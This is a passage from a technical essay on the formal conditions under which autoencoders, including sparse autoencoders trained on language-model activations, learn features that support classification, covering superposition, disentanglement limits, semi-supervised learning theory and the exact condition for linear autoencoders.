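# Formal Conditions for Autoencoders to Learn Class-Relevant Features

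## Autoencoders, sparse dictionaries and what counts as class-relevant

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called the code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Training needs no labels because each input is its own target. After training, people regularly discard the decoder and use the code to sort inputs into classes, such as cat or dog. This often works, which is a little surprising because the classes played no part in training.

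Much of the recent interest comes from research on language models, where researchers train sparse autoencoders on a model's internal activations in the hope that single entries of the code will correspond to concepts a person can name, such as a language or a profession. They use labels only after training, to check for this correspondence.

### The reconstruction objective

Write $x$ for an input, $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder. The code is $h = E(x)$ and the output is $\hat{x} = D(h)$. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to make this quantity small:

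$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - D(E(x_i)) \rVert_2^2$$

This is the squared error, calculated by subtracting the output from the input, squaring each coordinate of the difference, adding the squares, and averaging over the $N$ training examples. If the input is (3, 1) and the output is (2, 1), the error is 1. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) leaves the measure of difference open, and some autoencoders use cross-entropy instead, but squared error is the usual choice and the one most of the theory assumes.

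Without further restriction, the network could copy its input and reach zero error, so designers restrict the code. *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning* (2020) treats this restriction, or bottleneck, as part of what an autoencoder is. In the classic form, the code has far fewer numbers than the input, as in the definition in *Simplex Autoencoders* (2023). When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the result is closely related to principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

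The squared-error formula does not include the label, so the autoencoder learns to encode whatever lowers that error. This may include a lot of nuisance variation, meaning variation that carries no information about the label.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) restricts the code differently. Its code is usually longer than the input, but only a few entries differ from zero for any one input. Each entry is a latent, and a latent fires when its value is above zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the baseline version as

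$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and $\lambda$ fixes how much reconstruction the designer will give up for sparsity. The quantity of real interest is L0, the plain count of non-zero latents. L1 is a stand-in that gradient-based training can handle, and it has a side effect: it pulls every active latent towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with an older device called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

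$$h = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

The designer now picks L0 directly, the penalty disappears, and the loss is squared error alone.

In both versions the decoder is linear, so it multiplies each latent by one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. Each column is called an atom, and the full set of atoms is the dictionary. Under an L1 penalty the atoms usually have length one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains that if their length were not fixed, training could lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking all the latents and stretching all the atoms to match.

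A sparse code can have low reconstruction error without capturing any structure in the data. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE limited to one latent per input. It could reconstruct every input perfectly by assigning a latent to every possible direction.

### Why activations, and what superposition is

An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on activations from the language model GPT-4. An SAE can only rebuild its input by adding atoms together, so it suits data that are sums of parts, which raw images mostly are not. A dog in the left corner and the same dog in the right corner may share hardly any pixels, and no single direction in pixel space stands for "dog". Activations seem to suit SAEs better. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026),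 in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, date the first observations of linear structure to early work on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. They also cite Alain and Bengio, who found in 2016 that linear classifiers could detect properties such as the presence of a dog more easily in deeper layers of vision models.

Reading the network's neurons one at a time would be simpler still, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for using SAEs in *Position*.

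The assumption behind the method is the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, put it in a form that theorems can use. For every input, the activation is

$$x = Az = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Each $z_i$ is the strength of one concept, such as "the text mentions tennis" or "the text is a question", and $a_i$ is that concept's fixed direction. No $z_i$ is negative, and at most $K$ of them are non-zero for any one input. Peng and colleagues also require $A$ to satisfy a form of restricted isometry, which keeps different sparse combinations from producing the same activation. Under this hypothesis, an SAE estimates both $A$ and $z$ from activations alone, using $W_{\text{dec}}$ as the estimate of $A$ and the code $h$ as the estimate of $z$. Papers often call both concepts and latents "features", which makes it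 easy to assume that these estimates are correct.

The number of concepts $M$ normally exceeds the number of dimensions $d$, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small ReLU networks but warned that it was very unclear how far the findings carry over to real ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours stored in two dimensions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the same geometry. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise inner products of −½. If only the first concept is on, with strength 1, then measuring the activation along the three directions gives (1, −½, −½). ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes the reading exact. If all three concepts are on equally, the directions cancel, the activation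 is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this case from one where all three are off. Superposition therefore works as long as concepts are rarely on together.

Garg and colleagues distinguish two claims that are often conflated. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, while linear accessibility means that each concept can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The first does not imply the second. Shi and colleagues show this with two concepts in one dimension, $x = z_1 - z_2$, where each concept is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Estimating the first concept as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ fails only when both are on, and it explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each concept's variance, about 95% at $p = 0.05$. The best linear estimate explains half of each concept's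 variance, however rare the concepts are.

Their example, however, grades decoders on recovering a concept's value. If the task is only to classify whether the first concept is on, the linear rule "$x$ is above 0.5" also fails only when both are on, so classification is easier in this example. It is not easy in general. Garg and colleagues prove that for a linear readout to work on every combination of up to $k$ active concepts out of $m$, the number of dimensions has to grow almost with $k^2$, while non-linear methods need only about $k \log(m/k)$. They extend the lower bound to linear classification of on/off concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with a million concepts and 100 active at once, non-linear methods need roughly 920 dimensions and linear readouts need 20,000, while a typical language model layer has 4,096. These estimates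 set the unknown constants in both bounds to one, so only the size of the gap means much.

The linear representation hypothesis may also be false for some concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes recent work on concepts whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

### Four meanings of "class-relevant"

Take a label $y$ that is 1 for inputs in the class and 0 otherwise. Someone who calls a code class-relevant could mean any of these:

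- Retention: some function of the code, however complicated, gives the label. Equivalently, no two inputs with different labels share a code.
- Linear readout: a weighted sum of all the latents is above some threshold exactly when $y = 1$.
- Sparse readout: the same, but with non-zero weights on only a few latents.
- Single-latent match: one latent is above some threshold exactly when $y = 1$.

Each condition implies the ones listed before it but none of the ones after it. A theorem that establishes retention therefore does not establish whether any latent can be called a "cat latent". In their survey, Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction among showing that a representation contains a property, showing that a specified kind of decoder can read it, and identifying the underlying direction.

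In practice, people test for readout with probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, trained with labels on a fixed representation. A sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only a limited number of latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the standard benchmark version, in which high accuracy from very few latents counts as a sign that concepts and latents align. For each of 61 two-way classification tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to every latent separately and kept the best one. A one-latent probe is slightly more lenient than a single-latent match because it can give the latent a negative weight, and so accept a latent that is inactive on the class.

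Real codes never meet these conditions perfectly, so the comparison needs scores. Count the true positives (TP, in the class and flagged), false positives (FP, flagged wrongly), false negatives (FN, missed) and true negatives (TN). Then:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

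F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. This matters because sparse latents tend to correspond to rare classes, for which accuracy can be misleading. If one input in a hundred belongs to the class, a latent that never fires has 99% accuracy but an F1 of zero.

### Eight words, four codes

Suppose the data are eight words and the class is "animal". Here are four possible codes for the words, where 1 means a latent fires and 0 means it does not.

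| Word | Animal? | Parity code | Majority code | Two-group code | Animal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | 100 | 110 | 1000 | 100 |
| dog | yes | 010 | 101 | 1010 | 101 |
| salmon | yes | 001 | 011 | 0100 | 110 |
| trout | yes | 111 | 111 | 0110 | 111 |
| oak | no | 000 | 000 | 0000 | 000 |
| rose | no | 110 | 100 | 0010 | 001 |
| hammer | no | 101 | 010 | 0001 | 010 |
| spoon | no | 011 | 001 | 0011 | 011 |

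Each of the four codes gives each of the eight words its own pattern, so a decoder flexible enough to act as a lookup table could rebuild every word from any of the codes. All four codes satisfy retention, but they differ in how much the classifier still has to compute.

| Code | Best linear probe, all latents | Best probe on two latents | Best probe on one latent | F1 of best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
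| Parity | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Majority | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Two-group | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.67 |
| Animal | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |

In the parity code, a word is an animal when an odd number of latents fire. The latents fully determine the label, but a linear probe can do no better than predicting "animal" when at most one latent fires, which misclassifies oak and trout. In the majority code, a word is an animal when at least two latents fire. A linear probe can classify every word correctly if it uses all three latents, but not if it uses fewer. The two-group code has one latent for mammals and one for fish, and a probe that adds the two classifies every word correctly. The animal code is the only one in which a single latent, the first, fires for every animal and no other word.

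F1 does not rise steadily down the table. The best latent in the majority code scores 0.75, with one false alarm and one miss. The mammal latent in the two-group code scores 0.67, with precision 1 and recall ½, although it is much easier to describe and, of the two codes, only this one permits sparse readout. A middling F1 can come from a muddled latent or from one that has no false alarms but covers too little of the class, and distinguishing them requires looking at precision and recall separately.

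### Recovering a concept and matching a class

Theorems about SAEs mostly concern concepts, and a class need not be a concept. Peng and colleagues define two ways for an SAE to succeed. Direction recovery means that some learned atom has an inner product with the concept's true direction above a chosen cut-off, where both vectors have length one. Activation recovery means that some latent, counted as on when it exceeds some firing threshold, matches the presence of the concept across inputs with an F1 score above a cut-off. An SAE can meet one criterion and fail the other because direction recovery depends on the decoder and activation recovery on the encoder.

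Both require knowing the true concepts, which nobody does for a real language model, so researchers build artificial data in which the concepts are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) pair atoms with true directions one to one and report the average absolute cosine similarity (the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC). To evaluate firing, they match each latent to the true direction nearest its atom and score the latent as a classifier for that concept, using precision, recall and F1. Low reconstruction error cannot replace these checks. In the synthetic experiments of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true concepts.

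An SAE can recover every concept perfectly and still have no single latent that matches the class. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might store as two concepts, capital L and lowercase l. An SAE that recovered both exactly would permit sparse readout with two latents, but neither latent alone would match the class. If the two cases were equally common, each latent would score 0.67, the same as the mammal latent. Recovering the concepts gives a single-latent match only if the label corresponds to one concept. That is an assumption about the label, and improving the autoencoder cannot make it true.

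What must be true of the data, the labels and the training objective for a code learned by reconstruction to satisfy retention, linear readout, sparse readout or a single-latent match?

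## Why reconstruction alone cannot guarantee class-relevant features

Low reconstruction error guarantees that the code retains class information only when the code loses nothing, and it never guarantees a linear readout, a sparse readout or a single-latent match. Suppose someone relabels a set of pet photographs from "cat" and "dog" to "indoors" and "outdoors". The squared error does not depend on the labels, so the same encoder is still best. If its code suits one set of labels, that must come from luck or from some connection between those labels and the inputs.

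An encoder fails to retain the labels whenever it gives two inputs with different labels the same code. Therefore, only an encoder that gives each input its own code can retain every possible labelling.

### Four points and one bit

If an autoencoder encodes four equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), in a single bit, the bit splits the points into two groups, and the best decoder outputs the average of each group. If the bit records the first coordinate, the decoder outputs (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the squared error is 1 for every point. Recording the second coordinate gives the same error. If the bit records whether the two coordinates match, both groups average to (0, 0) and the error is 2. Splitting off one point from the other three gives an average error of 4/3.

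| What the bit records | Squared error | Accuracy if the label is the first coordinate | Accuracy if the label is the second coordinate | Accuracy if the label is whether they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Second coordinate | 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Whether they match | 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A one-bit code that records either coordinate minimizes reconstruction error, so the objective does not determine which coordinate is learned. Each of these codes predicts one labelling perfectly and another no better than chance. When the label is whether the coordinates match, minimizing reconstruction error rules out the only one-bit code that retains the label, because that code has twice the minimum error. A one-bit code can retain only four of the 16 ways to assign two labels to four points, and two of those four put every point in the same class.

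Real autoencoders show the same ambiguity. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) found that autoencoders with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on a ten-class image task.

### When the code loses nothing

A lossless code avoids the merging problem, but it cannot improve on its input. The data processing inequality makes this exact. Write $I(Y;X)$ for the mutual information between label and input, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The encoder computes the code $h$ from $x$ without access to the label, so anyone who already knows $x$ learns nothing more about the label from $h$. In symbols, $I(Y;h \mid X) = 0$. Expanding the joint information in two ways gives

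$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;h \mid X) = I(Y;h) + I(Y;X \mid h)$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(Y;h) \le I(Y;X)$. The two are equal when the code is lossless.

An encoder can change how simple the classifier may be. If the label is whether the coordinates match, the raw input has the same problem as the parity code for the eight words. It is lossless, but a linear probe on it classifies at most three of the four points correctly. A code with four latents, one for each point, is also lossless, and a linear probe on it can fit all 16 labellings. Both codes have zero reconstruction error. However, a probe on the four-latent code needs a labelled example of every point and has no basis for generalising from one to another.

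In *A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training*, Alberti, Seuret and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on the codes from ten configurations of convolutional autoencoder across six image data sets, and concluded that reconstruction error and accuracy do not correlate. Their results suggest that the relation depends on the classifier. With a three-layer neural classifier and Euclidean error, the correlation before fine-tuning was negative on all six data sets, between −0.38 and −0.78, so better reconstruction went with better classification (two of the six were not statistically significant). With a linear classifier, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.67, and only one, at 0.13, was significant. This is roughly what one would expect if reconstruction error is somewhat informative about what the codes retain but much less so about how well a linear classifier can use them, though ten configurations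 is a small sample.

### Disentanglement without labels

A stronger hope is that an autoencoder will learn a disentangled code, in which each factor behind the data, such as an object's shape or colour, affects only its own coordinate. If the label depended on whether one factor exceeded a threshold, such a code would give a single-latent match.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled code from inputs alone. Suppose the data come from two independent factors, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new factors with the same distributions, also independent, but each mixes both original factors. A model that starts from the rotated factors and undoes the rotation before producing an input generates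 exactly the same inputs as the original model. The inputs therefore cannot show which pair is the true one, and a code that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, because one can reshape each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the reshaping.

Rotating a code loses no information, so the code keeps whatever class information it had. The theorem concerns whether a factor can be isolated, and it applies only when the data-generating process is unrestricted. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, repeats that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The linear representation hypothesis with sparse concepts is one such assumption. Rotating a sparse code generally makes it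 no longer sparse, and the theorems on recovering sparse dictionaries use this fact.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They could not find an unsupervised way to identify the good runs. Settings that scored best on one data set matched or beat a random choice on a different data set only 59% of the time, even when the metric stayed the same. All of these models had dense ten-number codes and most of the data were simple rendered images, so the percentages may not carry over to SAEs.

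### Equal objectives, unequal information

The models in that study were variational autoencoders, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes and the decoder outputs a probability distribution over inputs. They can fail in a more basic way. Standard training minimises $D + R$. The distortion $D$ is a reconstruction error, the average negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true input. The rate $R$ measures how far the encoder's distributions lie, on average, from a reference distribution that does not depend on the input. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, derived the bounds

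$$H - D \le I(X;Z) \le R$$

where $Z$ is the code and $H$ is the entropy of the data. It follows that $D + R$ is at least $H$. A sufficiently flexible model can reach this minimum with a code that holds everything about the input ($R = H$), with a code that holds nothing ($R = 0$), or anywhere in between.

They found two models of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with nearly the same sum of distortion and rate, $D + R$, but very different rates. The first reached 80.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with a rate of 0.0004, and it reconstructed an 8 as a 3. The second reached 80.3 with a rate of 6.2, and its reconstructions seemed to preserve the digit's class and stroke width. By the data processing inequality, the first model's code held at most 0.0004 nats of information about the class, while telling ten equally common digits apart takes about 2.3.

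This failure occurs only if the decoder can model the data well without the code. The decoders in these two models can, because they predict each pixel from earlier pixels. An ordinary decoder trained with squared error can do no better than output the average input when the code is empty, which is a poor reconstruction. SAEs therefore largely avoid this problem, although the relabelling argument still applies to them.

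### Assumptions that connect inputs to labels

Training an autoencoder on unlabelled inputs and then a probe on a few labelled ones is a form of semi-supervised learning. Theorists studying when the unlabelled inputs help usually start from the cluster assumption, that inputs in the same cluster share a label. Most of the task is then to learn the clusters, and labels are needed only to identify each cluster's class.

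In *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*, Castelli and Cover (1996) treated the inputs as a mixture of two distributions, one for each class. According to the summary by Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) in *Unlabeled data*, the error falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples if the mixture is identifiable, meaning that the unlabelled data determine its components.

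Singh and colleagues dropped the requirement of identifiability and asked how much data it takes to find the clusters. With $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled points in $d$ dimensions, the typical spacing between neighbours is about $n^{-1/d}$ for the labelled points and $m^{-1/d}$ for the unlabelled ones. In their regression analysis, what matters when clusters do not overlap is how the margin (the smallest gap between clusters or width of a cluster) compares with these spacings:

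- If the margin is wider than the labelled spacing, the labelled points already reveal the clusters and unlabelled data add nothing.
- If it lies between the two spacings, unlabelled data help, and no purely supervised method can match the result.
- If it is narrower than the unlabelled spacing, neither kind of data reveals the clusters.

With ten labelled and a million unlabelled points in a unit square, the useful range runs from about 0.001 to 0.3, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the best case, when two classes are cleanly separated, the error can fall exponentially in $n$ instead of as $n^{-1/d}$, but the number of unlabelled points must also grow exponentially in $n$.

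Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution and assumed nothing about the labels. When the input distribution was smooth and the classifiers were simple ones on the real line, such as thresholds, this knowledge reduced the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that the same holds far more generally.

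They also showed that clusters can mislead. If two bell curves of equal width, one per class, are centred at 0 and 2, their mixture has a single peak at 1, exactly where the best boundary lies, so a method that looks for boundaries in sparse regions will avoid it. With centres at 0 and 4 and unequal widths, the density dips between the classes, but a boundary at its lowest point makes about a quarter more errors than the best one. A learner that knew both components were bell curves could fit them and place the boundary correctly, so these examples count against the low-density rule but not against Castelli and Cover's result. Even under a strict cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues show that the number of labels needed can fall by at most a factor of about $d$. With thousands of dimensions, that limit still allows a large saving.

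A different kind of assumption concerns what causes what. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, start from the idea that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. If the input causes the label, then more unlabelled inputs improve knowledge of $P(x)$, which says nothing about $P(y \mid x)$. If the label causes the input, as when a writer decides on a 7 and then draws it, then

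$$P(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

and the shape of $P(x)$ may reveal the classes. The paper proves no theorems and offers a reanalysis of published results. On seven regression data sets where the target plausibly caused some of the inputs, semi-supervised learning reduced the error every time (p = 0.0156). On nine where the inputs caused the target, there was no significant gain (p = 0.65). The team sorted the data sets by their own judgement, though they did so before the analysis.

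Later work mostly agrees. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing, and *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) finds that extra unlabelled causes do not help a Bayesian learner estimate the mechanism and may slow it down. Even in the favourable direction, *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) says only that unlabelled data can help in principle.

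### A guarantee for autoencoders

None of these results mentions an autoencoder. Epstein and Meir (2019), in *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders*, supplied the link by showing when clusters in the input remain separate in the code. Suppose the clusters are at least $\eta$ apart, the average reconstruction distance (not squared) is $\mu$, and the decoder never stretches a distance by more than a factor $C$. Take two inputs from different clusters, each with a reconstruction distance below $\mu + \epsilon$. Their reconstructions must be at least $\eta - 2(\mu + \epsilon)$ apart. Since the decoder stretches distances by at most $C$, their codes are at least

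$$\eta' = \frac{\eta - 2(\mu + \epsilon)}{C}$$

apart. If this is positive, the code retains the label for all such inputs. A narrower code also lowers the dimension in the bounds of Singh and colleagues, so fewer unlabelled points are needed to find the clusters.

In effect, the condition requires the reconstruction distance to be less than half the gap between clusters. In the four-point example, the gap is 2 and the one-bit code has a reconstruction distance of exactly 1, so the guarantee stops applying just when the code starts to merge points.

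Epstein and Meir tested three autoencoders on digit images. The measured gap between clusters shrank from 3.99 to 1.60 in a small network on MNIST, from 3.99 to 3.41 in a larger one, and from 1.58 to 0.12 on photographs of house numbers. The clusters stayed apart, but reconstruction was too poor for the theorem's formula to give a positive value in any of the three cases. The theorem shows how good reconstruction can protect class information, but it does not guarantee that this happened in these tests.

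### Are these assumptions plausible for activations?

These tests used images and standard benchmark data, so what follows for neural network activations is an argument and not a measurement.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the cluster assumption looks doubtful. Suppose each text activates 100 concepts, each with strength 1, and the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles. Two texts with no concepts in common then have activations about 14 apart, while two texts that differ only in whether they mention tennis are 1 apart. Nearby activations share most of their concepts, but not necessarily the one that defines the class. Epstein and Meir's condition would require a reconstruction distance below 0.5, which is a squared error below 0.25. Since the activation's squared length is about 100, an SAE would have to account for more than 99.75% of that squared length. Low average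 error cannot establish that the SAE has kept the tennis concept, although an SAE that fails this test may still have kept it, because its errors may lie in other directions.

The sample-size results are no more useful for activations, because the range in which unlabelled data help almost disappears in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a thousand labelled points have a typical spacing of 0.998 of the side of the unit cube, and a billion unlabelled points still have a spacing of 0.995. Treating activations as a mixture with one component per combination of concepts does not help either, because there are far too many combinations for any data set to cover. A theory of activations must let the concepts vary separately, as sparse dictionaries do.

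Whether the causal assumption holds depends on where the label comes from. A text's language shapes its words, and the words determine the activation, so the label is a cause of the activation and unlabelled activations may help. If a human rater reads the text and judges whether it is rude, the text causes the label. If the label is the model's own next word, the activation causes the label. In these last two cases, by the argument of Schölkopf and colleagues, unlabelled activations should not help if their distribution is independent of the mechanism that produces the label. This independence is questionable for a language model, because training adjusted the earlier layers so that later layers could predict the next word from their output. The activations may therefore already be arranged around distinctions that matter for prediction. Reconstruction is more likely to preserve a class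 that depends on those distinctions than an arbitrary class.

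## The exact condition for linear autoencoders

A linear autoencoder with $K$ latents keeps the $K$ directions in which the data vary most. If the class averages differ only along those directions, a linear probe fitted by least squares does as well on the code as on the original input. If they differ only along other directions, the classes all have the same average in the code. Autoencoders used in practice are rarely linear, but the linear case can be solved exactly, and part of the solution also applies to networks with non-linear encoders.

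### Principal component analysis

We subtract the overall average from the data, so that every coordinate has mean zero, and write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix. The variance of the data along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction $u_1$ with the largest variance, then the direction $u_2$ with the largest variance among those at right angles to $u_1$, and so on. These principal directions are eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and their variances $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are its eigenvalues.

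With $K$ latents, a linear decoder can only produce outputs in a $K$-dimensional subspace. The point of that subspace closest to an input is the input's perpendicular projection, so the best autoencoder for a given subspace outputs the projection. Its average squared error is the variance that the projection leaves out:

$$\sum_k s_k\,(1-\alpha_k^2)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the cosine of the angle between $u_k$ and the subspace. The $\alpha_k^2$ add up to $K$ and none exceeds 1, so the error is smallest when $\alpha_k = 1$ for the $K$ largest variances and 0 for the rest. The best subspace is therefore the one that $u_1, \dots, u_K$ span.

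*A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) traces this result to Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989). The result describes the best solution, which training may not reach. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) points out that the problem is not convex. *A prism hierarchy* shows that an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share weights can get stuck in directions where the data do not vary, if its initial weights are large enough.

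Even at the optimum, the objective fixes only the subspace. Multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) note in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that linear autoencoders learn the space that the top principal directions span but not the directions themselves. A linear readout still works after this change because the probe can undo the matrix, but sparse readout and single-latent match can fail because the matrix can mix every latent with every other.

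Penalties on the weights remove much of the freedom. Kunin and colleagues prove that with an L2 penalty (the sum of the squared weights), the decoder's singular vectors give the principal directions. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) describes a penalty that assigns one principal direction to each latent, in order of variance. But these are still directions of high variance, and whether any of them matches a class depends on the data.

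### When the class direction survives

Along any direction, the total variance is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between them. Suppose two classes are equally common and have averages $m$ and $-m$. Then

$$u^\top \Sigma u = \text{(within-class variance along } u) + (u \cdot m)^2$$

PCA ranks directions by the sum, so a direction full of nuisance variation can outrank one that separates the classes.

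Now fit a linear probe by least squares to the labels $+1$ and $-1$. Its weight vector is $\Sigma^{-1}m$, and its coordinate along $u_k$ is $(m \cdot u_k)/s_k$. A probe on the code has access only to $u_1, \dots, u_K$. It can therefore match the best probe on the whole input exactly when

$$m \cdot u_k = 0 \quad \text{for every } k > K$$

In words, the difference between the class averages must lie in the span of the top $K$ principal directions. This assumes that $s_K > s_{K+1}$, so that there is no tie for $K$th place, and that no $s_k$ is zero. With $C$ classes, all $C$ averages, measured from the overall average, must lie in this span. They span up to $C-1$ dimensions, so the code usually needs at least $C-1$ latents.

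When the condition fails only in part, the probe explains this fraction of the variance in the labels:

$$R_K = \sum_{k \le K} \frac{(m \cdot u_k)^2}{s_k}$$

Each term is the share of the variance along $u_k$ that lies between the classes. PCA picks directions by the denominator alone, which is the total variance along $u_k$, but the probe does better when the ratio is high. If each class has a bell-curve distribution with the same covariance, the best accuracy from the code is $\Phi\big(\sqrt{R_K/(1-R_K)}\big)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

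Take two dimensions. The class averages are $\pm\mu$ on axis 1, the within-class standard deviation there is $\sigma_1$, and axis 2 holds only nuisance variation with standard deviation $\sigma_2$. A code with one latent keeps axis 1 only if

$$\mu^2 + \sigma_1^2 > \sigma_2^2$$

| $\mu$ | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Variance on axis 1 | Variance on axis 2 | Axis kept | Accuracy from axis 1 | Accuracy from the code |
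|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.01 | 4 | 2 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.25 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |

In the top row, 99% of the variance on axis 1 lies between the classes, but the autoencoder discards that axis because axis 2 varies more. In the bottom row, the autoencoder keeps the class direction, mostly because of variation within the classes, since only 6% of the variance in that direction lies between them. It still loses no accuracy, because the best classifier on the original two coordinates is also right only 60% of the time. The condition concerns what the autoencoder discards, so it can hold even for classes that barely separate.

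The top row also depends on the units of measurement. If someone records axis 2 in units four times as large, $\sigma_2$ becomes 0.5 and the autoencoder keeps axis 1 instead, even though the classes remain exactly as easy to tell apart.

Partial failures can greatly reduce accuracy. Let the principal directions have variances 4 and 0.3, and let $m = (0.5, 0.5)$, so that the class averages differ equally along both. The first direction alone gives 60% accuracy, and the two together give 99.8%.

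### Balestriero and LeCun's analysis

Balestriero and LeCun approached the same question by training one encoder for both tasks. Let $X$ hold the inputs and $Y$ the labels, with one column per example. The encoder is $V$, the decoder is $Z$, and $W$ predicts the labels from the code:

$$\lVert W^\top V^\top X - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert Z^\top V^\top X - X \rVert^2$$

Their Theorem 1 gives the best encoder for any $\lambda$. Its $K$ columns span the solutions $v$, with the largest values of $\rho$, of the equation

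$$X(Y^\top Y + \lambda X^\top X)X^\top v = \rho\, XX^\top v$$

This becomes PCA as $\lambda \to \infty$ and ordinary regression on the labels as $\lambda \to 0$. In the two-dimensional example, each axis's score under the theorem is its between-class share of variance plus $\lambda$ times its variance. Using the top row of the table, axis 1 scores $0.99 + 1.01\lambda$ and axis 2 scores $4\lambda$, so the encoder keeps the class direction as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.33.

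The paper calls the two tasks aligned if the best encoder is the same for every $\lambda$. According to Proposition 1, this happens if and only if the top-$K$ eigenspaces of $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ have $K$ dimensions in common. The entries of $X^\top X$ measure how similar the inputs of two examples are, and those of $Y^\top Y$ show whether their labels agree. The paper does not include a proof, and the proposition needs two corrections.

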